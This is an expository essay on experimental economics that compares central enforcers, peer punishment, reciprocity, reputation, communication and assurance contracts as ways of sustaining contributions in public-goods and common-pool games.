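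Other groups had to hire the enforcer themselves. Before each round, every player received a dollar in small tokens and could pay some of it into a hiring fund. If the four players put in a total of 2 dollars or more, they got the enforcer; otherwise, they got their money back. Groups that had previously played without punishment hired the enforcer 85 percent of the time, and nine times out of ten they paid more than they had to. When they failed to hire it, they gave an average of only 0.71 tokens.

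Other players could instead pay to punish each other directly. They gave almost as much to the pool as the players with the hiring option, but earned $30.69 a round compared with $35.44, because punishing each other cost $5.86 per person and the hired gun cost only $1.35. Players with the hiring option earned about 15 percent more, though the gap narrowed over the last five rounds.

In another comparison, all players began with ten rounds of mutual punishment. Afterwards some could also hire the gun, and their groups did so 72 percent of the time. Players with this option earned about 40 percent more than those who could still only punish each other, and they spent $1.03 a round on mutual punishment instead of $4.74. The 40 percent figure probably overstates the benefit of the hired gun, because players who could only punish each other earned just $22.89 here, far less than the $30.69 in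 the other comparison. Andreoni and Gee have no explanation for this difference.

These results show that people will readily pay for an enforcer that is cheap and certain to follow its rule. Hiring the enforcer cost each group 2 dollars, while the theoretical gain was about 25 dollars a person. The hiring fund returned the money if contributions fell short, so paying into it was much safer than paying into the pool. The enforcer was a computer program, so it could not take bribes or play favorites.

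People also hand such powers to other people. Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Promoting Cooperation*, cite pirate crews, who elected quartermasters to share out the loot and keep discipline. They see two advantages in a single monitor. One person can judge the total punishment an offender should receive, which may end up too high or too low when several people punish separately. A sole monitor also knows that nobody else will do the job if they don't.

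### When enforcement stops

The main objection to a central authority is that people may obey only while they expect punishment, and may end up less willing to give than before. Once there is a fine, others can no longer infer much about a person from their contribution. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) cite several psychological studies in which punishment undermined people's trust in others. If conditional cooperators give because they expect others to, this loss of trust could substantially reduce their contributions.

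In *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, Mekvabishvili (2023) tested this with at most 186 people, mainly students in Georgia. They played in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.375.

The paper gives a total of 183, but its three treatments add up to 186. In two of the treatments, a computer inspected each player with 90 percent probability in the first ten rounds. An inspected player who had held anything back had a 90 percent chance of losing 2 tokens for each token withheld under the "strong" institution, and a 10 percent chance under the "weak" one. Before round 11, the experimenter announced that there would be no more inspections or fines. A control group played ten rounds without enforcement.

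| Institution | Expected fine per token withheld | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | – |
| Weak | 0.18 | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| Strong | 1.62 | 18.5 | 8.6 |

With this MPCR, a selfish player will give only if the expected fine is at least 0.625 per token. The strong institution's expected fine was well above that, and players gave 92 percent of their tokens. The weak institution's was less than a third of the required amount, so selfish players should have given nothing, yet players gave 82 percent on average. Players who are already fairly willing to give apparently need a much smaller threat than the formula implies.

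The weak institution inspected players but never fined anyone, which is hard to reconcile with its design. An average contribution of 82 percent means that at least 117 of some 650 decisions fell short of full contribution. If each of these carried an independent 9 percent chance of a fine, the chance of no fines at all would be about 1 in 60,000. Players under the weak institution earned more than those under the strong one, where early fines reduced earnings so much that players did no better than the control group.

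When enforcement ended, contributions fell at once under both institutions, and by round 20 they were a little over 7 tokens. Mekvabishvili concludes that central punishment, weak or strong, crowds out people's own motivation to cooperate, since both groups then gave much less than the control group had. But the control group played only ten rounds, so the comparison is between its first ten rounds and the other groups' second ten. The control group was also unusually generous. Burton-Chellew and West's survey implies an average contribution of about 7.6 tokens out of 20 over the first ten rounds, which is less than Mekvabishvili's players gave after enforcement ended. A control group that played all 20 rounds without enforcement would have made the test much more convincing.

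Not everyone stopped giving. Among players who had given at least half their tokens in eight or more of the enforced rounds, 88 percent under the strong institution and 71 percent under the weak one still gave at least half in round 11. If strong enforcement destroyed the will to cooperate, we would expect the strong institution to have the lower percentage.

An earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, which Mekvabishvili also describes, supports the objection too. Players in groups of five cooperated under a device that made cooperation profitable, then cooperated less once it was removed. In a field study by Gneezy and Rustichini, a day-care center began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. A defender of authority can answer that this fine was small and parents treated it as a price. A fine has to be large enough to deter people, and a small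 one may work less well than no fine at all.

Hobbes argued that the common power must be permanent because people who unite under one command for a single battle or war will fall out again afterwards. On this view, the collapse in contributions after round ten, when the enforcer left, shows that the enforcer was needed. This answers the objection that compliance is temporary, but not the objection that enforcement leaves people less cooperative than they were before.

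Supporters of central authority can answer the second charge with experiments that found the opposite effect. Stagnaro and colleagues (2017), whose design Mekvabishvili adapted, had people play ten rounds under central punishment and then decide how much money to share with someone who had no say. Those who had played under effective punishment shared more. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) likewise found that enforcing cooperation in one game could increase it in another. People may therefore learn from good enforcement to expect decency in general, even if they become wary in the game where the fines have just been removed.

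Contributions can also fall while an authority is still in place. Under Mekvabishvili's weak institution, they began to decline after the fourth round, while inspections continued but had not led to any fines.

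## The case for punishment among equals

Advocates of peer punishment, in which members pay from their own earnings to reduce the earnings of others, argue that a group doesn't need a ruler, because an outside enforcer can leave or stop imposing fines while the group's members are always there. They say free riders make enough people angry to get punished even when the punishers don't profit, and that free riders who expect this will contribute. Fehr and Gächter give the example of the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities threw strike breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing on their own in chapel.

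### Adding a second stage

Economists study peer punishment by adding a second stage to the public-goods game. After everyone has contributed, the players see what each of the others gave. They can then spend their own tokens to destroy another player's. In many experiments, one token spent destroys three.

Selfish players would never punish anyone in the second stage, because punishing costs them money and earns them nothing in that round. If everyone knows this, the threat of punishment deters no one, and nobody contributes in the first stage. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't help, for the same reason as in the basic game.

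Suppose, though, that the four contributors in the running example are willing to punish. They have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. To cancel the 14 tokens gained by free riding, they need to spend 4.7 tokens between them, or about 1.2 each. To remove the free rider's whole lead over them, they need to spend about 1.8 each, which leaves all five players with 22.2. If the free rider sees this coming and contributes, nobody spends anything and everyone earns 30. A central authority, by contrast, has to pay for inspections even when everyone obeys. (The comparison flatters peer punishment a little, because players in the game see each other's contributions for free.)

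Punishment costs much more when free riders are common:

| Full contributors | Free riders | Each contributor has | Each must spend to cancel all the free riders' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 18.7 |

A lone contributor doesn't have the resources to punish free riders. Peer punishment therefore takes few resources to protect existing cooperation but many to start it, unless the threat alone is enough.

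### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter tested the two-stage game on 112 students in Zurich, in groups of four with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. Forty were "partners", who stayed in the same group, and 72 were "strangers", whose groups changed at random every round. The screen listed the other players' contributions in a random order, so even partners couldn't tell who had given what in earlier rounds.

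Players punished by assigning points, each of which destroyed 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. The first two points against the same person cost 1 token each and further points cost more, so that ten points cost 30 tokens in total. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, 12 more than by contributing. If the three contributors each assigned the free rider one point, they would destroy 13.2 tokens, just enough to make free riding unprofitable.

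| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed everything, while 53 percent of the same group contributed nothing in the last round without it. Strangers also gave far more when they could punish, but they never settled on a common standard. Their most common contribution in the last round was 15 tokens, which only 14 percent of them chose.

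Contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined, so the threat alone was enough to raise them. They fell as soon as the experimenters removed the punishment stage, much as they did when Mekvabishvili's central enforcer left, so experience with peer punishment doesn't seem to teach people to contribute without it.

High contributors did most of the punishing, and they punished low contributors more heavily the further they fell below the others' average. Players occasionally punished above-average contributors too. Partners who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points. For a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything, this would cut earnings from 44 tokens to about 14, while the punishers would keep about 21 each. The students thus punished the worst free riders more than was needed to deter them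 or even to equalize earnings. These heavy fines made punishment costly for the group in the early rounds.

After being punished, partners who had given less than the full amount raised their contributions in the next round in 89 percent of cases, and strangers did so in 78 percent.

Strangers had a small chance of meeting again, which might have given them a selfish reason to punish. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions with 48 "perfect strangers", who knew they would never meet anyone twice. These students contributed and punished much like the ordinary strangers, and some punished even in the last round.

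Their better-known experiment of 2002 also used one-time meetings. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* describes groups of four with 20 money units each, in which a player could give up one unit to take three away from another player. Contributions rose over the rounds when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. The textbook gives a multiplier of 1.4, or an MPCR of 0.35, while the earlier experiment's multiplier was 1.6. The punishment is called "altruistic" because any benefit goes to the offender's future partners rather than to the punisher.

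Students may be unusually responsive to peer punishment. Casari and Pancotto (2013) compared students with members of the general population from the same area and found that peer punishment increased cooperation only among the students. The students cooperated less than the other group without punishment but more with it.

### Anger and strong reciprocity

Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, explain these results by strong reciprocity, a tendency to cooperate if treated fairly and to punish those who don't cooperate. Someone who expects favors in return can gain from ordinary reciprocity, but a strong reciprocator punishes without any prospect of gain. In the terms used so far, this person is a conditional cooperator who will also pay to punish.

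The proposed motive for punishing free riders is anger. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine that they had contributed 16 francs, that two others had contributed 14 and 18, and that they then ran into the fourth member, who had contributed only 2. Their median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. It was 4 when the other three contributions were 3, 5 and 7 francs. People who imagined being the free rider expected slightly more anger than people in the other role reported, which helps deterrence because the threat of punishment deters only people who expect it.

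None of these 33 people played the game, and an imagined encounter can't show that anger causes punishment. Later evidence gives the idea only partial support. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, people surveyed said a large violation would bother them about 12 percent more than a small one, but people in the field did not punish the large one more. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023), people played a prisoner's dilemma with costly punishment. Players punished defectors less when they could tell the defectors how they felt, but expressing the same feelings privately made no difference. Punishment therefore seems to be partly a way to tell offenders something, not just a way to relieve the punisher's feelings.

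Cooperators and punishers are also less clearly the same people than the theory suggests. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that people inclined to free ride on contributions still do their part in punishing.

A few strong reciprocators may be enough to sustain cooperation. According to *The nature of human altruism* (2003), a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, or a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect, depending on the environment. Suppose only one of our five players is a strong reciprocator, who will pay whatever it takes to stop a free rider from staying ahead. If one of the other four keeps everything while the rest contribute, the strong reciprocator spends 10 tokens to destroy 30, and both end up with 14. A selfish player who expects this would rather contribute and earn 30. All four selfish players may therefore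 contribute, and the strong reciprocator would then never have to pay to punish anyone.

If the other four all keep their tokens from the start, the same player can't do much with 6 tokens against four people who have 26 each. Without a punishment stage, even a majority of cooperators struggles to sustain contributions, because a single free rider keeps lowering the average they try to match.

### How punishers could have evolved

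Someone who punishes at a loss earns less than someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others. Leaving it to others is called second-order free riding. Punishers should therefore disappear, as unconditional contributors do in evolutionary models.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson offered a solution in a 2003 model based on group selection, in which groups compete and the more cooperative ones tend to replace the others. Without punishers, group selection has difficulty preserving contributors, because a free rider is 20 tokens ahead of the contributors in the same group no matter how rare free riders are. But a punisher's disadvantage compared with a contributor who doesn't punish shrinks as free riders become rare.

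Suppose the group in the running example has three punishers, one contributor who never punishes and one player who free rides once every 20 rounds. Canceling that player's gain costs each punisher 1.6 tokens, or an average of 0.08 tokens a round. Competition between groups then has to make up for a loss of 0.08 tokens instead of 20. It could easily do so, since a fully cooperative group earns 150 tokens a round and a group of free riders earns 100. In simulations by Boyd and colleagues, cooperation survived in much larger groups with punishment than without it.

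Gintis had proposed a related explanation in 2000. When war or famine threatens to break up a group, its selfish members have little reason to protect their future relations with each other, so they stop cooperating when the group most needs them to. Strong reciprocators keep cooperating, and groups with enough of them are more likely to survive.

These models show only that strong reciprocity could have evolved. They depend on groups staying different from each other, and too much migration would mix punishers and free riders. Punishers also have to become common in at least one group before punishing becomes only a small disadvantage. The models often end with a mixture of free riders, punishers and contributors who don't punish, which resembles what experimenters find.

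### Is it self-interest after all?

Punishing often benefits the punisher in everyday life, because people keep meeting each other. If one player in the running example spends 4.7 tokens to cancel a free rider's gain, and the free rider contributes everything from then on, the punisher gets 6 tokens back every round. A selfish player would gladly make that investment. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that people would pay to punish in a common-pool game. Fehr and Gächter point out that these players had material reasons to punish, because they stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations.

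Some of the punishment among Fehr and Gächter's partners may also have been an investment. Partners received about 0.42 punishment points for each token they fell below the others' average contribution, compared with 0.24 among strangers. We would expect this difference if people punish more when they will benefit from the offender's improvement, although partners also had a clearer common standard to enforce.

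Perfect strangers had no such prospect. They might have hoped to start a wave of punishment that would eventually benefit them, but *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* calculates that the chances of meeting again in such experiments are too small for this to be a good strategy. It also describes an experiment that delayed the information about who had been punished, so that punishing someone could not change that person's behavior in the next round. If people punished to teach free riders a lesson, they should have punished less under this delay, but they punished slightly more.

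A subtler version of the self-interest view accepts that people punish strangers at a loss but treats this as a mistake. If human instincts developed in small groups whose members met repeatedly, an urge to punish would usually have paid off, and it may misfire in an anonymous laboratory. Fehr and Henrich discuss whether strong reciprocity is adaptive or maladaptive. *Unobserved punishment* counts its result against the misfiring explanation as well, because delayed information makes the laboratory even less like ordinary life. But an instinct that ignores anonymity might ignore a delay too. The offenders also learned of the punishment eventually, so punishers could still use it to send them a message.

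Anger doesn't settle the matter, since it can be sincere and still have evolved because neighbors treated angry people better. Fehr and Gächter treat the evolutionary origin of punishment as a separate question and don't try to answer it. For a group that wants to do without a ruler, the fact that people punish matters more than why their ancestors did, although the origin would help predict where people will punish. If the urge is a by-product of living among the same people, it may fade as people get used to dealing with strangers. Ten rounds were not enough for that in Zurich, where strangers' contributions held steady or rose. Some anthropologists, however, doubt that people in small societies often give something up to punish others.

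### Choosing to live with punishment

In most of these experiments, players could not choose the rules. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose peer punishment. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two communities and played a public-goods game within it, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one community kept and members of the other, the sanctioning community, could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either added one token to another member's earnings or removed three.

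Because the multiplier was fixed, the MPCR fell as a community grew. With all 12 players in one community, it was 0.13, and a player who kept all 20 tokens gained 17.3. But the 11 others could cancel this gain by spending about half a token each on punishment.

In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007), most players avoided the sanctioning community at first. The cooperative players who joined gave a lot and punished free riders harshly, which lowered their own earnings in the early rounds. Later the sanctioning community became more profitable, and most of the others joined. By the last round 93 percent of players were there, contributing an average of 19.3 tokens, while those outside contributed 3.2. Members of the sanctioning community earned 51.4 tokens, out of a possible 52 if everyone contributed everything, so they were spending almost nothing on punishment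 by then.

Players were at first reluctant to join a punishing community, whereas groups in the hired-gun experiment usually hired the enforcer. But those groups had already played ten rounds without punishment and may have been readier for a change. In a later experiment, Gürerk told new players how earlier ones had fared. The new players were less reluctant to join a punishing community, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment along the way.

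Gürerk also tested punishment and rewards separately. A community that could only punish did as well as one that could do both, but in a community that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell. One likely reason is that cooperators mostly rewarded each other, which gave free riders little incentive to change.

The migration suggests that peer punishment can spread as people leave less successful groups for more successful ones, without one group conquering another. The migration could also have ruined the sanctioning community by filling it with newcomers who contributed but left the punishing to others. Such newcomers did little harm here because, by the end, there was hardly anyone left to punish.

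Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria set in advance: by the last round, at least three quarters of players had chosen the sanctioning community, and its members contributed and earned significantly more than those outside it. In Zurich, 97 percent chose it and contributed almost everything.

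The results were weaker in Warsaw and Oxford. Members of the sanctioning community contributed far more than outsiders in both cities, but did not earn significantly more. In Oxford only 64 percent of players had joined by the last round, and members earned 42.6 tokens compared with 41.3 for outsiders. Valencia counted as a success even though members contributed only 10.7 tokens on average. People in all seven cities came to prefer a community with sanctions, but the nearly full cooperation of the original experiment was much less common.

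## The case for reciprocal contribution without punishment

Punishment among equals removes the ruler but still relies on fines, which advocates of reciprocal contribution want to remove too. Under their approach, each member contributes only as long as the others do, so a free rider loses what the others would have given, and nobody has to pay to destroy anyone's earnings. Conditional cooperators already behave somewhat like this, but in the laboratory they mostly respond to each other's low contributions by lowering their own. The advocates answer that people can attach stricter conditions to their contributions, and that most real groups last longer than ten rounds.

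### Taylor's reply to Hobbes

The political theorist Michael Taylor made this argument in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976) and rewrote it with less algebra in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). He argues against Hobbes's case for the state, which he considers the most persuasive one. He accepts for the sake of argument that people are selfish and that keeping everything is the dominant strategy in a single round. But he thinks a one-round game has little to do with anything important in the real world, where people face the same problem repeatedly and don't know which time will be the last.

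The backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a ten-round game starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose the five players in the running example all follow one rule: contribute everything in the first round, and afterwards only if all the others did so in the previous round. A player who stops contributing earns 44 tokens instead of 30 in that round, but nobody contributes after that, so the player earns 20 instead of 30 in every later round.

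Whether stopping pays depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Let *w* be the weight on the next round, meaning the value today of a token that the player would receive one round later. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the game may end first. A selfish player keeps contributing if

$$14 \le 10\,(w + w^2 + w^3 + \dots) = \frac{10\,w}{1-w}$$

This holds when *w* is at least 14/24, or about 0.58. In general, withholding a token gains a player 1 − *m* now, where *m* is the MPCR, and costs *nm* − 1 in each later round, so the condition is

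$$w \ge \frac{1-m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

This requirement isn't very demanding. If players discount the next round only because the game might end, a weight of 0.58 means the game lasts 2.4 rounds on average. For CORE Econ's four irrigation farmers, the required weight is only 0.08, so a one-in-ten chance of another season would be enough.

The right-hand side equals the level of assortment that unconditional contributors need in order to spread. In both cases, a free rider must miss out on enough of the other members' contributions. Assortment does this by keeping free riders away from contributors, while under Taylor's rule a free rider starts among contributors and causes them to stop contributing.

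The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any feasible set of earnings in which each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. In the running example, each player can guarantee 20 tokens. Everyone contributing 20 can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can everyone contributing 5, and everyone contributing nothing is always one. The theorem thus shows only that it is possible for selfish people to cooperate without a ruler.

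Taylor's rule also requires at least some members to insist that everybody contribute. If each player is satisfied when any three others contribute, one player can stop without consequences and earn 44 tokens every round.

A smaller group can sometimes keep contributing despite a permanent free rider. Four contributors earn 24 tokens each, which is better than 20, and they can sustain cooperation if each stops as soon as one of the other three does. The required weight rises to 0.78, because a contributor who stops loses only 4 tokens in each later round. But everyone would rather be the fifth player, who free rides. Taylor compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, and he doesn't think theory can predict who will end up contributing.

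Delays make cooperation harder to sustain. If the others take two rounds to react, the free rider gains 14 tokens twice and the required weight rises from 0.58 to 0.76. With a delay of three rounds, it rises to 0.84.

### Mistakes and large groups

Olson's group of 1,000 seems to pass Taylor's test. With the multiplier still at 1.5, the required weight is 0.67, only slightly higher than for five players. If one failure to contribute makes the other 999 people stop, the person responsible loses a lot. But as Olson saw, nobody would notice the failure. Taylor thinks this is the main reason large groups cooperate less, since members can respond only to what they can monitor.

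Even perfect monitoring would not be enough, because people forget payments, fall ill or send money to the wrong account. If each player has a 2 percent chance of failing to contribute by mistake in each round, the probability of a round without an error is 0.90 in a group of five but only 0.36 in a group of fifty. Under the strict rule, the first error ends contributions permanently, on average around the tenth round in the group of five and within the first two rounds in the group of fifty.

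Mistakes also weaken the reason to contribute, since cooperation may soon collapse anyway. They have the same effect as an extra chance that the game will end, so the weight on the next round has to be higher to make up for them. The table keeps the multiplier at 1.5.

| Players | Required weight without mistakes | Chance of an error-free round | Required weight with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
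| 10 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.36 | impossible |

With more than 21 players, no amount of patience is enough. Larger groups do better if the MPCR stays at 0.3, because fifty players then need to place a weight of only 0.05 on the future without mistakes, or 0.13 with them. Selfish players would have good reason to contribute, but the first mistake would still end the arrangement within a round or two.

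If a group tolerates a few missing contributions to allow for mistakes, a free rider can pass as someone who made a mistake. In a group of fifty, an average of one person per round fails to contribute by mistake, so the group would have to tolerate at least one missing contribution, and usually more.

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled how reciprocity could evolve in groups formed at random. Strict reciprocators, who need everyone else to contribute, do well once they are common but have trouble getting started. If half the population are strict reciprocators, one of them has a 1 in 16 chance of being grouped with four others in a group of five. In a group of fifty, the chance of being grouped with 49 others is about 1 in 560 trillion. More tolerant reciprocators can benefit from cooperation in mixed groups, but so can the free riders in those groups. Boyd and Richerson concluded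 that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

People don't seem to follow Taylor's rule. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, notes that players in her experiments got angry at those who broke agreements, scolded them and sometimes paid to fine them, but never stopped cooperating for good in response. This was sensible, because once a group stops contributing, each contributor loses as much as the free rider does from then on. It would be better if only the free rider lost, or if nobody had to risk contributing before the others had committed.

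### Refusing to help free riders

Members of a group usually help each other in other ways too, such as lending tools, recommending each other for jobs and looking after each other's children. They can refuse this help to free riders while still contributing to the shared good, so the other contributors don't suffer. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when people help those who have helped others, rather than those who have helped them.

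Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, tested the idea on 114 students in groups of six. In some rounds the students played a public-goods game. In others, each student could pay to help one other group member. The recipient gained more than the helper paid but could not return the favor directly. Everyone played under a pseudonym, and a screen showed each potential recipient's past choices in both games.

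In ten groups that alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, contributions to the public good started high and stayed high. Another nine groups played eight public-goods rounds in a row before they began to help each other, and their contributions fell as usual. The alternating groups also earned more from the public good. In those groups, a student who had refused to contribute was more likely to be refused help in the next round.

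All the groups then played four more public-goods rounds. About half of them learned in advance that there would be no more helping rounds, and their contributions fell quickly. The other groups kept contributing, although they had no more helping rounds either. This suggests that reputation sustained the public good only while the students expected to need a good reputation. *Strategic investment in reputation* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2004) likewise found that people change their strategy in the public-goods game depending on whether their choices will affect their reputation.

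In 2009, David Rand and colleagues compared rewards with fines in groups of four whose members stayed together and could recognize each other from round to round. Depending on the treatment, players could pay 4 units after each public-goods round to reward another player with 12 units, fine them 12, or do either. Rewards sustained contributions as well as fines did and left players with higher earnings. When players could use both, rewards were associated with higher contributions, while fines reduced earnings without raising contributions.

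If the five players in the running example had the same option, two who rewarded each other would each gain 8 tokens a round. A contributor with four such partners would gain 32 tokens, so a free rider who lost all four would give up more than twice the 14 tokens gained from the pool. This may be why rewards worked better for Rand and colleagues than in Gürerk's experiments, where a token spent on a reward gave the recipient only one token, so two players who rewarded each other gained nothing.

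But the generous exchange rate also makes rewards look better, because much of the extra money came from the rewards themselves, which would have been worth exchanging even without a public good. It can also tempt contributors to overlook free riding, since a contributor who stops trading rewards with a free rider gives up 8 tokens a round if the free rider would have kept reciprocating.

For a free rider, being refused help resembles a fine, since losing 12 expected tokens feels much the same as paying 12. But Milinski and colleagues argue that refusal needs no special rule or urge to punish, because a person who refuses to help saves money. This is an advantage over peer punishment, at least when the help is a one-way gift. However, a computer in their experiment recorded everyone's behavior accurately and showed it to everyone. Real groups may lack such a record, and neighbors have to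 rely on gossip, which may be mistaken or malicious.

People may also prefer not to rely on reputation alone. Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes a later experiment in which participants could choose what kind of group to join, and preferred one where they could both build a reputation and punish free riders. They seldom punished anyone, and those they did punish were mostly the worst offenders.

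### Talking it over

Hobbes thought covenants were only words if nobody could enforce them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting group members talk, fine each other, or do both.

Eight players shared a common-pool resource that worked much like the lake described earlier. In each round, a player had 10 or 25 tokens to divide between the resource and a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token. A token in the resource paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group put there. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the resource, but selfish players would put in a total of 64.

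In the groups that could talk repeatedly, players first made ten decisions without communicating. They then met face to face before each later round, agreed on what each should invest, and returned to their terminals to decide in private. Afterwards they learned the group's total but not who had broken the agreement.

Ostrom reports the results as a percentage of the most the group could have gained from the resource. On this scale, putting every token in the safe investment scores 0 and the selfish equilibrium scores about 40.

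| What players could do | Tokens each | Percentage of the possible gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37 | – |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | –3 | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100 | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62 | 13% |
| Fine each other | 25 | 39, with the improvement lost after the cost of fines | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85, or 69 after the cost of fines | – |
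| Agree on their own system of fines | 25 | 93 | 4% |

Talk was enough to sustain the shared good when players had 10 tokens each. With 25 tokens, players could do much more damage by breaking their word, and talk brought only about two thirds of the possible gain, with large differences between groups. This was still nearly as much as groups kept when they talked once and could then fine each other. Fines without talk brought no gain once their costs were subtracted.

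The best result in the 25-token game came from groups that agreed on their own fines, which is evidence against doing without punishment altogether. But only four of the six groups given this choice did so. The other two reached 56 percent and had a defection rate of 42 percent. The groups that managed to agree may have been more cooperative to begin with, and all these players had taken part in earlier sessions, so the fines probably don't explain the whole result.

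Taylor's theory can't explain why talk worked. The players knew that the experiment would last no more than two hours, and selfish players would have ignored each other's promises. Talk also greatly increases cooperation in games that people play only once, where nobody can respond to a broken promise in a later round. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, considers two explanations. Discussion may make people identify with the group, or it may lead them to follow social norms, such as keeping promises. She favors the second explanation. Ostrom's observations fit it well, since most players kept their promises and those who didn't often returned to the agreed amount after a scolding.

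In other experiments, too, talk worked better than fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes one in which players moved avatars around a computerized landscape to collect tokens from a shared stock. Paying to punish each other didn't improve their harvests unless they could also talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a test with a public good with nonlinear benefits and costs. Informal agreements raised cooperation, while peer punishment made no difference with or without them.

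The evidence is less favorable when members benefit unequally from the good. In an experiment that the economist Noussair helped design, such groups cooperated and earned more when they could both talk and punish than when they could do only one. They still earned well below the maximum, because most of their agreements reflected a concern for equality, which can conflict with maximizing total earnings. Groups that talked before they could punish rarely needed to punish, but groups that began by punishing were less likely to reach an agreement later.

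Scolding is at most a mild form of enforcement, which a purely selfish player would ignore. Ostrom quotes one player's complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". The remark was certainly meant to hurt, so a skeptic could call it punishment. But it cost nothing to make, took no money from anyone and could not damage anyone's reputation, because nobody knew who had broken the agreement. The stronger objection is that this kind of talk is possible among eight people in a room but not among eight thousand.

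Even small groups can fail if the temptation is large. Taylor describes the International Whaling Commission, which 17 countries set up after the Second World War without any enforcement power. In the 1950s and 1960s its members often rejected the quotas biologists recommended or agreed on higher ones, and some countries ignored even those. Hunters brought the blue whale and the fin whale close to extinction.

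### Offers that take effect only if others join

Members can break promises they make in discussion. Economists have therefore designed procedures in which people make binding offers that take effect only if enough others do the same, so nobody has to contribute first and hope that others follow.

The simplest form is an assurance contract, which refunds all contributions if the total falls short of a target. In one version of the running example, the pool pays each player 24 tokens once it holds 80. Without refunds, a player who gives 16 tokens when nobody else gives anything ends up with 4. With refunds, the same player ends up with 28 if the others also give 16 and 20 if the total misses the target, so the player can't lose tokens by contributing.

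Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that players fund the good efficiently in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on implausible choices. Their theory assumes that players know how much the others value the good. Laboratory experiments by Bagnoli and Michael McKee in 1991 broadly supported the theory, but in an earlier experiment by Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, refunds raised contributions without ensuring that the good was reliably funded. A refund removes the fear of wasting money, but players may still offer too little in the hope that others will make up the difference.

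The basic game has no target, but a contract can create one. Suppose five players can sign a contract to each contribute all 20 of their tokens, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. If the other four sign, signing earns a player 30 tokens instead of 20. If at least one of them refuses, everyone ends up with 20 whether or not that player signs, so a player who expects a refusal has no reason to sign.

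In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying signers a bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 1 token, a player who signs gets 21 when someone else refuses, compared with 20 for not signing. Signing is now a dominant strategy, so Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. If all five players understand it, they all sign, and the promoter never has to pay the bonus. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas later found in laboratory experiments that such bonuses help groups fund public goods.

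Requiring every signature also makes the contract vulnerable to mistakes. If each of fifty people has a 2 percent chance of failing to sign, the contract succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Failure is much less harmful than under Taylor's rule, though, because everyone gets their money back and the group can try again. The promoter could require fewer signatures, but this lets someone free ride. If four signatures out of five are enough and only four players sign, the signers earn 24 tokens each and the fifth player earns 44.

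Christoph Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler proposed a more flexible procedure in 2018. In its simplest form, each member states the smallest number of contributors, including themselves, at which they will contribute. The procedure then finds the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. If all five members answer "five", they all contribute. If one refuses, nobody pays anything, and the members can change their answers in the next round.

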